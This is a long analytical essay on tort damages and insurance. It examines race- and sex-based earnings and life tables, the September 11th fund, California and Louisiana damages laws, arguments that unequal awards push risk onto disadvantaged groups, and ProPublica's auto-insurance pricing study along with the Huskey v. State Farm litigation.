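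Some Canadian judges have gone further than Weinstein did in disregarding sex. His 2008 opinion cites *Walker v. Ritchie* (2003), in which an Ontario court used earnings figures for the entire population instead of figures for one sex. But Canadian practice was not uniform. In a 2004 article that Weinstein cites in the lead-paint case, the legal scholar Elizabeth Adjin-Tettey was still criticising "female-specific contingencies", adjustments to a woman's damages based on past patterns in women's working lives.

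### Blending the tables or using the best one for everybody

Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States created a compensation fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Families who accepted its money gave up most rights to sue. The lawyer in charge, Kenneth Feinberg, published charts so that families could estimate their awards.

The first charts used the average working life of both sexes for everybody. Some people objected that the estimates were outdated and biased. The Department of Justice denied this in the fund's final rule, *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* (2002), but announced new charts that used the male working-life table for everybody. Feinberg also adopted the male rate of pay growth over a career, which was higher. The department explained that this would raise awards for all claimants and allow for women working more in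 future, and no estimate went down.

In the earlier example, blending would value both people at $45,000 a year for 37.5 years, or about $1.69 million each. This would leave the combined bill almost unchanged but reduce the higher award by about $312,000. Levelling up, which uses the more generous figures for both, would give each person $2.0 million and add $600,000 to the bill without reducing either award. Taxpayers paid the extra cost of levelling up in the September 11th fund, but in a lawsuit the defendant would pay it.

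California's legislature did not say which of the two it wanted. In 2019 it passed SB 41, which Engstrom and Rabin describe as the first law of its kind. The resulting statute, *Cal. Civil Code § 3361* (2019), took effect on January 1, 2020 and provides that damages for lost earnings "shall not be reduced based on race, ethnicity, or gender". Forensic economists have since had to ask what baseline the award must not be reduced from, as the consultancy J.S. Held's *How Has Civil Code 3361 Impacted Economic Damages* explains. If a man's award falls from $2.0 million to $1.69 million because his economist used a table that includes women, he could argue that the reduction was based on gender. On that reading, Californian economists would have to follow Feinberg and use the highest table for everyone.

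A bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act of 2025* (2025), has clearer wording. It would forbid federal courts to use any projection of future earnings that takes race, ethnicity or sex into account, which suggests using a single table. It would offer states guidance but not bind their courts, where Americans bring most injury claims. A similar bill died in committee in 2016, and its supporters tried again in 2023.

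The 2025 version has not become law. In mid-2026 the Senate bill was still with the Judiciary Committee, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *Fair Calculations in Civil Damages Act of 2025*. WTFVote's tracker page of the same title listed the House bill at the same stage. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

The California statute and the federal bill both deal only with earnings. Neither would have helped McMillan, because he sought the cost of his care. Under either one, a defendant could still use a racial life table to argue that a Black plaintiff will need fewer years of care.

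### Are separate tables more accurate?

Damages in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, are supposed to put injured people back where they would have been without the injury, which is a different task from deciding whom to protect beforehand. On that view, an award should match what the particular person lost. If employers would have paid a woman 20% less than a man, the landlord who poisoned her as a child did not cause that gap, and an award based on men's pay charges him for it. Engstrom and Rabin report that defenders of separate tables by race and sex regard the gaps as a symptom of wider social problems. Goodman, who favours dropping the tables, accepts that leaving out race and sex may make awards much less accurate, because both correlate with earnings and length of life.

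The 2009 survey suggests that forensic economists found this argument convincing for sex but much less so for race, since fewer than half said they would use race for a child.

The racial table is not always the most accurate guide, though. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the boy in the lead-paint case was both Hispanic and the son of two graduates. His relatives' education was better evidence about his future than a national average, and the family's expert testified that removing the Hispanic statistics would not materially change his opinion. The forecasts also span decades. A child who was four in 2015 would probably work until the late 2070s, and a table of past wages can predict that child's pay only if the gaps between groups stay about the same.

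When a court knows nothing else about a child, a table split by race and sex may still predict pay better than a blended one. But courts already reject some information that would improve a prediction. In the Utah case, the defendant in the baby's death was her father, who argued that he should owe less for her lost earnings because his own violence at home had made her less likely to finish high school. He may have been right about her chances, but the judge refused to let him benefit from them.

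An employer who discriminates is not the defendant, so the father's case is more extreme than the landlord's. But the father's case still shows that the accuracy argument needs a further premise about which causes of low pay a court may hold against the victim. The critics answer that race and sex should not be among them, even if this makes awards somewhat less accurate. The defenders reply that the defendant then pays for other people's discrimination.

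Blended tables can also hurt the people they are meant to help. *A Closer Look at Race, Ethnicity, and Gender Neutral Models* (*Journal of Forensic Economics*, 2025) simulated children's lifetime earnings thousands of times to compare neutral estimates with estimates that accounted for race, ethnicity and sex. Earlier studies had looked only at how far children would go in school, but this one also included differences in earnings among people with the same level of education. It found wide variation within racial and ethnic groups and concluded that neutral models can disadvantage individual members of protected groups. The findings mainly concerned girls, for whom race, ethnicity and sex interact.

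The basic reason is that a blended figure is an average, so it lowers the estimate for anyone whose own group is above that average. American women now complete college more often than men, for example, so using a single graduation rate for both sexes lowers the schooling that an expert projects for a girl, even though using a single pay table raises her projected pay. Her award could rise or fall as a result. The simulations only compare one set of estimates with another, so they don't show which set would be closer to what children actually go on to earn.

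Life expectancy is a simpler case. In the 2012 tables, a woman of 20 could expect to live another 61.9 years, compared with 59.6 for both sexes combined. If she needed $100,000 of care a year, using the combined figure would reduce her award by $230,000 before discounting, and if she lived as long as the average woman, she would run out of money more than two years before she died. This supports choosing tables separately for each part of an award, but it gives little support for using separate wage figures for men and women.

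### Blended tables still follow the victim's income

Suppose an accident leaves both the lawyer and the cleaner unable to work, and a blended table gives each of them another 25 years of work. The lawyer earns $200,000 a year and the cleaner earns $30,000, so their lost earnings are $5.0 million and $750,000. The lawyer's award is nearly seven times as large despite the equal number of years, because neither SB 41 nor the bill in Congress stops an expert from starting with the victim's own salary.

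The September 11th fund went further than either but had the same result. For children, students and many people who had only just started work, its staff generally used the average pay of all American earners, which was $32,864 in 2000. A child's race, sex and family background therefore did not affect the earnings figure. For most adults, however, the victim's own pay was still the basic factor, and awards in the first charts ranged from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $3 million.

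Awards for death also differ because they exclude what the victim would have spent on themselves. *Final Report*, an account by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues of how they ran the fund, explains that this deduction reduced awards much more for single people without dependants than for married people or parents. It also notes that low earners often consume more than 100% of their income, since part of what they live on comes from other sources. Under the usual method, the family of such a person would have no lost earnings to claim. The fund adjusted its consumption rates so that every family would receive something.

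It also paid a standard sum for pain and emotional loss as part of each award, regardless of income. This was $250,000 for each person who died, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant. If a cleaner and a banker had each left a spouse and two children, both families would have received $550,000 for this part, and the banker's family would have received more only for lost earnings.

Feinberg came to doubt the value of basing part of each award on the victim's earnings. The report describes firefighters' widows asking why they were receiving less than stockbrokers' widows, and families concluding that the government thought less of the person they had lost. He suggests that a future fund might do better to pay every family the same amount, which would also be quicker. He admits that this would be rough justice, since a sum that greatly improves the finances of a waiter's family may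 not cover a banker's mortgage. But his proposal is for a public fund, and an ordinary court that awarded everyone the same amount would have to give up the principle that damages replace what the victim lost.

### Louisiana's limit on unauthorized immigrants

Some recent law has moved away from equal awards. In May 2025 Louisiana enacted a limit on what immigrants without legal status can recover after a car accident. The House gave its final approval by 74 votes to 24, according to the Louisiana Legislature's official bill history, *HB436* (2025). The law took effect on August 1.

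The Louisiana Legislature's *Liability for damages; prohibition of award; unauthorized alien* (2025) bars courts from awarding past wages, future wages or *general damages* to a person who is unlawfully present in the United States, in any action arising from an automobile accident. General damages compensate for losses that have no set price, such as pain, distress and lasting disability. The law makes an exception for claims on an insurance policy that names the immigrant and covers accidents caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers.

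Plaintiffs can still recover medical expenses, as the defence lawyer Peacocke (2026) explains in *Louisiana Enacts Important Tort Reform Legislation*. Peacocke describes the limit as applying to personal injury actions, but the statute confines it to car accidents, so it would not apply to an immigrant hurt by a falling crane.

Suppose a citizen and an unauthorized immigrant are passengers in the same car and suffer the same injury. Each has $40,000 in medical bills, $30,000 in lost wages and pain that a jury would value at $80,000. The citizen can recover $150,000 and the immigrant $40,000, so the immigrant's injury counts about 0.27 times as much as the citizen's. The law set no such limit before 2025, but Peacocke says that in practice unauthorized immigrants did not claim lost wages, because doing so would have let the other side raise their immigration status at trial. For many of them,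 the new loss will therefore be the money for pain and disability.

The accuracy argument partly supports the rule on wages. A court might reasonably doubt how long someone without permission to work would have kept an American job, and states already disagree about this. According to the defence firm Turner Padget's *Calculating the Proper Measure Damages and the Undocumented Worker*, some courts exclude future American wages, others leave the matter to the jury, and a few allow them whatever the person's status. But doubts about future work cannot justify refusing wages the person had already lost by the trial, and they are irrelevant to compensation for pain. NIPNLG (2025), an immigrants' rights organisation, calls the law "mean-spirited".

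The September 11th fund did the opposite. Its staff got assurances from the immigration service that undocumented families could apply without reprisal, and it accepted claims from the families of 11 undocumented people who died.

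## Do lower damages give companies a reason to shift danger onto some people?

Before anyone is injured, a company can estimate the damages a court would award. A company that wants to minimize what accidents cost it will do more to protect people whose injuries lead to large awards. Avraham and Yuracko (2017), in *Torts and Discrimination*, argue that American damages awards therefore encourage businesses to "target" people by race and sex. As Dominioni explains in *Biased Damages Awards*, "target" here means only redirecting a danger that nobody set out to create.

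### The school buses

The clearest example comes from an earlier draft that Avraham (2015) presented under the same title. A bus company serves private schools, some for boys and some for girls, in White and Black neighbourhoods. Some of its buses are modern and safe, others are older and riskier, and its drivers vary in skill. The manager asks for a plan to halve the cost of accidents. The staff suggest sending the best drivers and safest buses to boys' schools in White neighbourhoods, and the worst to girls' schools in Black neighbourhoods. The legal department says the plan is lawful and that rejecting it might breach the manager's duty to the company.

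Dominioni's figures give an idea of the saving. Multiplying average 2015 incomes by a 35-year working life puts the lost earnings of a White boy at $2,115,680 and those of a Black girl at $1,074,850. Suppose the two groups are the same size and that, over some period, one accident on the safer buses and three on the older buses each leave a child unable to work.

| | Safer buses go to the White boys | Safer buses go to the Black girls |
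|---|---|---|
| White boys disabled | 1 | 3 |
| Black girls disabled | 3 | 1 |
| Children disabled in total | 4 | 4 |
| Lost earnings the company pays | $5.34 million | $7.42 million |

The staff's plan reduces the bill by 28% but prevents no injuries. A manager who minimizes damages will therefore send the older buses to the Black girls every year. If the manager counted injuries instead, they would have no reason to prefer either plan and could rotate the buses between the schools.

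Injuring a girl can cost a company as much as injuring a boy, or more, because her longer life expectancy adds years of care. In Dominioni's calculation, a White girl's lost earnings are about $846,000 lower than a White boy's. Her life expectancy is 4.8 years longer in the tables Avraham uses, so her care would have to cost about $176,000 a year, before discounting, to make up the difference. Avraham describes the same possibility for a company that tests both breast implants and chin implants. The company would normally spend less on testing breast implants, which mostly women use, but might spend more on them if medical costs and pain made up most of its liability.

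### The Hand formula

Lawyers often define negligence with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, who set it out in a 1947 decision. According to Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, a defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would have prevented, and L is the size of the loss. A company can do the same calculation for itself, using the award it expects to pay as L.

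In the lost-earnings example, the two people's awards were $2.0 million and $1.4 million. A company could spend $100,000 on a precaution that would reduce either person's risk of death by the same 6 percentage points. Protecting the person with the larger award would save the company $120,000 in expected damages (0.06 × $2.0 million), more than the precaution costs. Protecting the other person would save only $84,000, so the company would have a financial reason not to do it.

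The unequal awards affect the company's decision only when a precaution costs between $84,000 and $120,000. At $50,000 the company would protect both people, and at $150,000 it would protect neither.

A blended table valuing each person at about $1.69 million would make the expected saving about $101,000 in both cases, just enough to justify the precaution. But if the precaution cost $110,000, blending would leave both people unprotected, while separate tables would protect one of them. Valuing both people at $2.0 million would protect both.

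Part of the problem is that awards leave out a loss everyone shares. Porat notes that in most states an award for a death includes nothing for the pleasures of life the dead person has lost. If courts added the same $1 million to every award for this loss, the precaution would save $180,000 in one case and $144,000 in the other, and the company would buy it for both.

Courts officially set the same standard of care whatever the victim's income, but they take income into account when they award damages. Porat calls this a misalignment. Suppose a court valued each life at $1.7 million when deciding what care was reasonable. The $100,000 precaution would prevent an expected loss of $102,000, so leaving it out would be negligent in both cases. But for the person with the smaller award, the company would still expect to save $16,000 by being negligent and paying the damages.

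In *Tort Damages and Discrimination*, Hylton points out that companies would have the same incentive if they had to pay for every injury they caused, negligent or not, because they would still compare the cost of a precaution with the award. The Hand formula is therefore not the cause of the incentive.

### Care and activity

A company can respond to unequal damages awards by changing how carefully it does something, or how often and where it does it. Avraham gives the example of an imaginary FedEx manager, who could tell drivers to slow down in White neighbourhoods but not in Black ones, which is a change in care. Because slow driving takes time, the manager could also send more trucks through Black neighbourhoods, which is a change in activity. If hurrying doubled the risk of each trip and rerouting doubled the number of trips, a Black neighbourhood would have four times as many accidents.

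A factory owner's level of care might depend on whether they install equipment to reduce pollution, and their level of activity on where they build. An owner who expects smaller damages awards in a Black neighbourhood has a reason to build there and then not install the equipment.

Courts can control how carefully a company acts more easily than what it does or where. A judge may find a company negligent for speeding or for leaving out a filter, but will seldom ask why its trucks take one road rather than another. A uniform speed limit doesn't stop a company from rerouting its trucks to places where it would owe lower damages for injuries.

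Insurance weakens the incentive for ordinary drivers. Avraham notes that car insurers raise a driver's premium after an accident without considering the victim's race or sex. A driver who pays only the higher premium has no financial reason to prefer one victim to another, so the incentive should be strongest for large companies that pay their own claims.

### Do companies act on the incentive?

Avraham looked for signs that companies make these calculations. He cites a leaked 2005 Wal-Mart memo that proposed adding physical tasks to every job to discourage unhealthy applicants, whose medical benefits would be expensive. He also cites a 1991 memo by Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, which suggested moving polluting industries to low-wage countries because illness there costs less in lost earnings. The first memo dealt with staff benefits and the second with the cost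 to society, so neither is about damages. Avraham acknowledges that no leaked document confirms that companies choose sites in the United States based on expected liability.

Avraham then turns to three areas where some groups face more danger than others. In health care, a 1990 study of New York hospitals found higher rates of negligent injury in those that served more minority patients. A 2002 report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, found racial gaps in the quality of care even among patients with similar insurance, incomes, ages and illnesses. Low damages are unlikely to explain much of the second finding, since adults with similar incomes can usually claim similar lost earnings. He also cites a 2008 study suggesting that minority and White patients in the same hospital got the same standard of care, and that the gaps were between hospitals. A hospital might spend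 little on safety because its typical patient would win little in court, but it might also have less money.

Polluting sites are more common in poor and minority neighbourhoods, but Avraham says evidence of causation is lacking. Cheap land could attract factories, or poor families could move in for the cheap housing after factories open. The law professor Vicki Been proposed the housing explanation but later found little evidence for it. Her finding makes it more likely that companies chose places where disadvantaged people already lived, but it doesn't explain why.

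In Dickson County, Tennessee, a landfill contaminated the wells of Black and White families. The county commissioners voted to settle lawsuits with several White families and ignored a Black family. Avraham interprets the vote as a sign that the commissioners worried more about liability to White families, but prejudice or political influence would explain it equally well.

Most American children with lead poisoning are Black or Latino as well as poor. Legal scholars have argued that landlords have less reason to remove lead paint when the children at risk would receive small damages awards. This is plausible, but landlords also have little reason to pay for the work when their tenants can't afford higher rent.

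Isolating the effect of damages would require comparing places where awards differ but land prices, rents and political power do not. Hamilton (1995), in *Testing for environmental racism*, examined where commercial hazardous-waste companies planned to expand between 1987 and 1992. The areas they chose were 25% non-white on average, compared with 18% for areas without a net expansion. Hamilton tested three explanations: discrimination, residents' willingness to pay for a cleaner environment, and their readiness to organise against a site. The size of court awards was not among them, and it would have been hard to separate from willingness to pay because both rise with income.

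Changes in the law offer a better test, since they can alter damages while the neighbourhood stays the same. In *The Demographics of Tort Reform*, Rubin and Shepherd used state-level data from 1980 to 2000 to study how limits on malpractice claims affected accidental deaths. They found that, overall, women, children and the elderly benefited less from the reforms than men and middle-aged people, and might have been harmed. This fits Avraham and Yuracko's theory, because earlier research had found that many such reforms reduce compensation most for women, children and the elderly. But these differences are by sex and age rather than race, and the reforms could have affected deaths in other ways, such as by changing how much medical care people used.

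In a separate study, the same two economists concluded that restrictions on lawsuits had saved thousands of lives, although smaller awards should on their own lead companies to take less care. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called that study junk science in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005).

No study discussed here shows that race-based damages are the reason a group faces more danger. Ellen Bublick, who reviewed Avraham and Yuracko's article for the online journal Jotwell, agreed with their conclusion but thought they had not fully developed the empirical evidence. They argue mainly from arithmetic, which shows that the incentive exists but not how often anyone acts on it. Comparing accident rates or lead-paint removal before and after a law like California's ban on race-based reductions in damages would be more informative.

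### Does targeting reduce the cost to society?

Economists who study law usually judge tort rules by whether they minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions. By that test, targeting people whose injuries bring lower damages can look desirable, and Avraham admits that showing otherwise is "an extremely difficult argument to make".

He illustrates the economists' case with two children, a White boy and a Black girl, whose parents have the same jobs and pay. An injury would cost either child $1 million in medical care, pain and similar losses. It would also cost the boy $1 million in future earnings and the girl $500,000. A better driver would reduce each child's risk of injury from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is worth $2,000 to the boy (0.1% of $2 million) and $1,500 to the girl. If the better driver costs $1,800 more, it makes sense to hire that driver for the boy, but the girl would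 be better off keeping the ordinary driver and receiving $1,600 in cash.

But nothing in tort law makes the bus company give her the $1,600. Competition might force it to charge the girls' schools less, though this could help only its customers. People who live beside a truck route or a factory pay no fare that could be reduced. Even for customers, $1,600 might not be enough, because people often demand more money to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, as Dominioni points out.

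Targeting can help the people it affects. In a reply to Hylton's post, Avraham imagined an obstetrician who earns $300,000 but pays $150,000 for liability insurance. In a poor neighbourhood with a lower standard of care, the doctor might earn $200,000 and pay $20,000 for insurance. Moving there would leave the doctor $30,000 better off, and the residents might prefer this to having no obstetrician.

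The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue that courts should aim only at efficiency and leave governments to help disadvantaged people through taxes and benefits. Avraham replies that real tax systems also have failures, so changing tort law may work better in practice. A general benefit would also reach many people who had faced no extra danger, and a girl who received it would still ride the older bus.

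Avraham and Yuracko also argue that targeting is inefficient even by economists' own standards. Part of their case is that separate tables are out of date, but that is a better reason to update the tables than to blend them. Avraham adds that a few people with extreme incomes or lifespans might explain the differences between group averages. He checked this for men and women and found that these extreme cases could not, in general, justify treating them as one group.

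Their argument about discrimination is stronger. Employers who expect women to leave may not train or promote them, which gives women more reason to leave and appears to confirm the employers' belief. The girl's low expected wage may therefore understate what she could produce. If discrimination accounted for the whole $500,000 gap in the example, the better driver would be worth $2,000 for her too, and a company that refused to hire one would save money but cost society more.

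They also argue that people care about equal treatment, so unequal protection causes a harm that damages leave out. Avraham concedes that supporters of this view have not said how much weight equality should get, or what to do about people who prefer inequality.

Kaplow's work on accurate awards helps to show that the choice of table matters when injurers can predict whom they might hurt. A driver in an unfamiliar town can't predict this, so tailoring the award to the victim won't change how the driver behaves. A dispatcher who knows the neighbourhoods can choose a route based on the difference in awards. Economists who equate damages with social harm welcome this, but for anyone who thinks equal injuries are equally bad, more accurate awards only help companies shift harm onto people whose injuries lead to lower damages.

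Avraham also considers a driver whose brakes have failed and who must hit either a Black girl or another child. He says a company should tell its drivers to choose at random, because always hitting the Black girl could damage social cohesion. A vehicle programmed to minimize expected liability would hit the child for whom the company expected to pay less in damages.

### Why banning racial tables is not enough

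A ban on racial tables would not remove the incentive, because awards would still depend on income. Suppose a blended table gives everyone 37.5 years of work, and average pay is $60,000 in one neighbourhood and $40,000 in another. Before any deductions, the lost earnings for a death would be $2.25 million in the richer neighbourhood and $1.5 million in the poorer one. The $100,000 precaution would save the company $135,000 in the richer neighbourhood and $90,000 in the poorer one, so the company would buy it only in the richer one. Dominioni notes that because Black Americans earn less on average and often live in separate neighbourhoods, awards tied to income also push danger towards Black neighbourhoods.

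Hylton thinks courts would find it much harder to exclude socio-economic status than race. Avraham and Yuracko do not ask courts to exclude socio-economic status. Their later article, *Valuing Black Lives* (2018), argues that racial tables are unconstitutional but does not challenge the idea that the value of an injury depends on earning potential.

Porat sees a contradiction in how courts treat income. If asked why companies owe the same care in rich and poor areas, courts would rightly answer that everyone's life and limbs have the same social value. But they award higher damages to people with high incomes. Porat argues that, by the logic of those awards, companies should be more careful around rich people, just as they should be around expensive property.

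Blended tables would change the incentive most in the school-bus example, because the passengers are children. But if courts looked at the parents' education instead, as in the Brooklyn lead-paint case, the bus company would still have a reason to send its safest buses to schools where more parents have degrees.

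## What do insurers' expected claims measure?

An insurer's *expected claims* are the average amount it predicts it will pay for a person, place or activity. Insurers have far more data for predicting ordinary losses, such as leaking roofs and dented cars, than a company planning around expected liability has for predicting court awards. But an insurer pays for a harm only if several other conditions are met, and most of them have little to do with how badly anyone was hurt. A city that used expected claims to decide where to send building inspectors would therefore be relying on a figure that reflects those conditions as well as harm.

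### From a harmful event to a payment

For one neighbourhood, let N be the expected number of harmful events in a year, r the share that lead to a claim, s the share of those claims that the insurer pays, and z the average payment. Expected claims are then

N · r · s · z

If h is the average harm done by one event, the neighbourhood's total harm is N · h. Dividing expected claims by total harm gives the implied weight:

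w = r · s · z / h

N cancels out because more events raise harm and expected claims in the same proportion. The other factors determine how much each event counts.

The share of events that lead to a claim depends on whether people have insurance, know what it covers and trust the company enough to file one. About half of the estimated $1 billion in losses from homes and businesses destroyed in the 1992 Los Angeles riots was uninsured, according to *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, a 2017 ProPublica investigation published with Consumer Reports. An objective based on claims would have counted the uninsured losses as zero.

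Whether the insurer pays depends on how closely it examines the claim and how hard the claimant can push back, often with a lawyer's help. *State Farm settles more than 900 lawsuits in Oklahoma* (Hand, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the company settled with homeowners who said they had not received adequate repairs or replacements for storm-damaged roofs. A settlement doesn't establish that the company underpaid, but a roof that an insurer declines to replace adds little to its claims record unless the owner contests the decision.

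The average payment partly tracks harm, since a worse crash usually costs more, but it also depends on the price of what was damaged, the policy limit and the insurer's method of valuation. Owners of 90,000 used cars tried to sue State Farm together over how it calculated the "actual cash value" of cars damaged beyond repair. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled 10 to 7 that they could not proceed as a class, because State Farm was entitled to offer evidence that it had paid individual owners fair value (Bloomberg Law, *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action*, 2026). An owner who thinks the payment was too low may now have to sue alone, which is seldom worthwhile for one used car.

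Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 insured homes and 100 equally serious leaks a year.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 100 | 100 |
| Share of leaks that lead to a claim | 80% | 50% |
| Share of claims the insurer pays | 90% | 80% |
| Average payment | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Expected claims | $720,000 | $280,000 |

A leak in B counts 0.39 times as much as a leak in A because the separate gaps multiply. The widest gap, in the share of leaks that lead to a claim, would by itself make a leak in B count 0.63 times as much as one in A.

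Insurers split the total into frequency and severity, terms that can mislead an outsider. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, which describes the investigation's methods, defines them as used in the two location factors California allows car insurers. *Frequency* is the number of claims divided by the number of policies, and *severity* is the amount paid divided by the number of claims. By these definitions, A has a frequency of 8% and a severity of $9,000, while B has 5% and $5,600. Someone who read the words in their everyday sense would conclude that B's leaks were both rarer and milder, but the figures measure only claims and payments.

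### Why the same figure suits a premium

An insurer's premiums have to cover its payouts, and it pays nothing for a leak that nobody claims for. Before expenses, it should therefore charge $720 a home in A and $280 in B. If it charged by the number of leaks instead, every home would pay $500 and the residents of B would subsidise A's claims.

American law mostly requires premiums of this kind. In the 1940s insurers accepted state regulation in exchange for exemption from federal antitrust law, and most states then forbade "unfairly discriminatory" rates. According to ProPublica, the model legislation defines unfair discrimination as price differences that do not fairly reflect differences in expected losses and expenses.

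So low expected claims help B's residents by lowering their insurance premiums, but hurt them if a city uses the same figures to choose which roofs to inspect. Both can happen even if the forecast is perfectly accurate.

### Car insurance in four states

For the 2017 investigation, reporters set out to check whether insurers price by expected claims. Drivers in mostly minority neighbourhoods had long paid more for car insurance, and insurers had long replied that accidents there cost more. The reporters asked every state and Washington, D.C., for records of what insurers had paid out in each zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them.

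ProPublica divided the liability payouts in each zip code by the number of insured cars kept there to get an *average loss* per car. The main analysis held the driver constant by using a data company's price quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record, excellent credit and a 2016 Toyota Camry. For each insurer, the reporters fitted one curve relating price to average loss in minority zip codes and another for the remaining zip codes, then compared the two curves in areas with high losses.

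| State | Insurers charging over 10% more in minority zip codes with similar losses | Minority share of residents used to define those zip codes |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 33 of 34 | over 50% |
| Missouri | 21 of 25 | over 50% |
| Texas | 9 of 18 | over 66% |
| California | 8 of 21 | over 66%, with low incomes and many uninsured drivers |

In Illinois the gap was about the same at every level of risk, while in the other states it appeared only in the riskiest areas. Some insurers, including Allstate, Geico and Liberty Mutual, charged about 30% more on average in minority zip codes, and one small Illinois insurer in the Pekin group charged roughly double.

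In East Garfield Park, a mostly minority Chicago zip code, insurers paid out $172 a car each year. In Lake View, a largely White one, they paid out $216. Yet Geico quoted the imaginary teacher more for liability cover in East Garfield Park ($409) than in Lake View ($338). For each dollar that insurers typically paid out, she would have paid $2.38 in East Garfield Park and $1.56 in Lake View.

The Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, objected that insurers do not collect information about race. That does not answer a finding about zip codes, for the same reasons that deleting race from the hospital algorithm was useless. A USAA spokesman pointed to congestion and car theft. But congestion should be reflected in the liability payouts, which the study held constant, and liability insurance does not pay for stolen cars.

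California's insurance department raised a stronger objection, that a single insurer's losses in a zip code can differ from the average across all insurers, so a high price might reflect that company's own experience. ProPublica could test this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its internal losses in a 2015 filing. Using those figures, the gap for its Allied subsidiary rose from 14% to 21%. One company's result may not hold for the others, but it would be odd if private data justified higher prices in minority areas for nearly every insurer in Illinois.

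Another weakness is that the average payment in Illinois, Missouri and Texas reflected whatever cover people had chosen to buy. If White areas buy higher limits, their recorded losses overstate the cost of providing the teacher's standard policy there, and some of the price gap is legitimate. California's records were adjusted to a single minimum level of cover, which removes this problem. The gaps there were less common but did not disappear.

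ProPublica could not establish why the gaps exist. One possible cause in California is a rule that lets insurers pool zip codes with too few claims for reliable statistics. ProPublica found that companies often grouped sparsely populated areas, which tend to be whiter, in ways that assigned those areas a lower risk than the state's data implied. Another possible cause is *price optimization*, in which an insurer adjusts prices for things other than expected losses, such as a customer's reluctance to shop around. Maryland banned the practice in 2014, but nobody had studied its effect on minority neighbourhoods.

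All of this concerns the gap between premiums and claims, but the fault in the leak example is the gap between claims and harm, which would remain even if premiums matched claims exactly. If Geico had priced both Chicago zip codes exactly by average loss, the figures of $172 and $216 would still be no guide to how many people had been hurt in either place. Liability insurance pays the people a driver injures, wherever they live, but the study assigned those payouts to the place where the insured car was kept. A city that put pedestrian crossings where average loss was highest would be putting them where careless drivers keep their cars, which may not be where those drivers injure people.

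### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 over how it handles claims. Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner in the state, joined the case in March 2023. Hail damaged Huskey's roof in June 2021. She says it took nearly four months and 20 to 30 conversations to get a partial payment, which covered only damage inside the house. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof covering from Wynn's home and those of three neighbours. According to her complaint, a White neighbour also insured by State Farm had similar damage, sent in less paperwork, and got an answer about three months sooner and fuller cover.

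The plaintiffs allege that State Farm uses algorithms to predict which claims may be fraudulent, that the algorithms use information correlated with race, and that the company examines Black customers' claims more closely as a result. They do not allege deliberate prejudice. They also describe a feedback loop, in which extra scrutiny of Black claimants uncovers more fraud among them and so appears to justify further scrutiny.

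The plaintiffs' statistics come from a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. State Farm settled 39% of White customers' claims within a month, compared with 30% of Black customers' claims, and it asked for more material from 46% of White claimants and 64% of Black claimants. The plaintiffs suspect that some people give up on their claims. If they do, their losses won't appear in the claims record, and a model trained on that record will predict that Black homeowners need less.

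The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) let part of the case go ahead. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether State Farm discriminated. State Farm objected that the survey might not have controlled for anything besides race, and the judge left that question for later.

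The surviving claim rests on a section of the Fair Housing Act that forbids discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. Lenders require home insurance, and the judge held that handling insurance claims is part of that service. She dismissed a claim that State Farm had made the homes "unavailable", because neither woman had adequately alleged that its delays forced her out. She also dismissed a claim that treated insurance as financial assistance, because an earlier appeals decision had ruled out that argument. Huskey could not seek an order changing State Farm's practices, since she was no longer a customer.

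State Farm also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which stops general federal laws from overriding state insurance law. The judge saw no conflict, because Illinois also bans racial discrimination by insurers and requires them to settle claims promptly and fairly.

The case has moved slowly since then. In February 2024 a magistrate judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He limited the first exchange of evidence to that question. In January 2025 the court protected State Farm from some of the plaintiffs' demands and refused most of their request to force disclosure, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* records that the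 two sides were still gathering evidence in February 2026. No court had yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other Black customers.

### Who should pay for high expected claims?

Even a perfect forecast of claims doesn't settle who should pay for them. *Actuarial fairness* is the principle that each person's premium should equal their own expected claims, plus a share of expenses. Under *solidarity*, people share the cost whatever their risk. If half of an insurer's customers have expected claims of $600 and the other half $1,000, premiums before expenses would be $600 and $1,000 under actuarial fairness, and $800 for everyone under solidarity.

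Defenders of actuarial fairness say nobody should have to pay for risks that other people bring. They also argue that when insurance is voluntary, customers who cost the insurer $600 may refuse to pay $800, and as they leave, the premium climbs towards $1,000 for those who remain. Supporters of solidarity reply that many risks, such as an inherited disease, are not anyone's choice. The argument about customers leaving is weaker for car insurance, because almost every American state requires drivers to buy it.

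Real systems mix the two. Since 1972 Illinois has required each car insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, but prices for property damage cover can still vary. In ProPublica's analysis, most insurers' price gaps between similarly risky neighbourhoods were much smaller in Chicago than in the Illinois figures. State Farm's main car insurer, for instance, had a ratio of 0.995 in the city and 1.19 in the Illinois figures.

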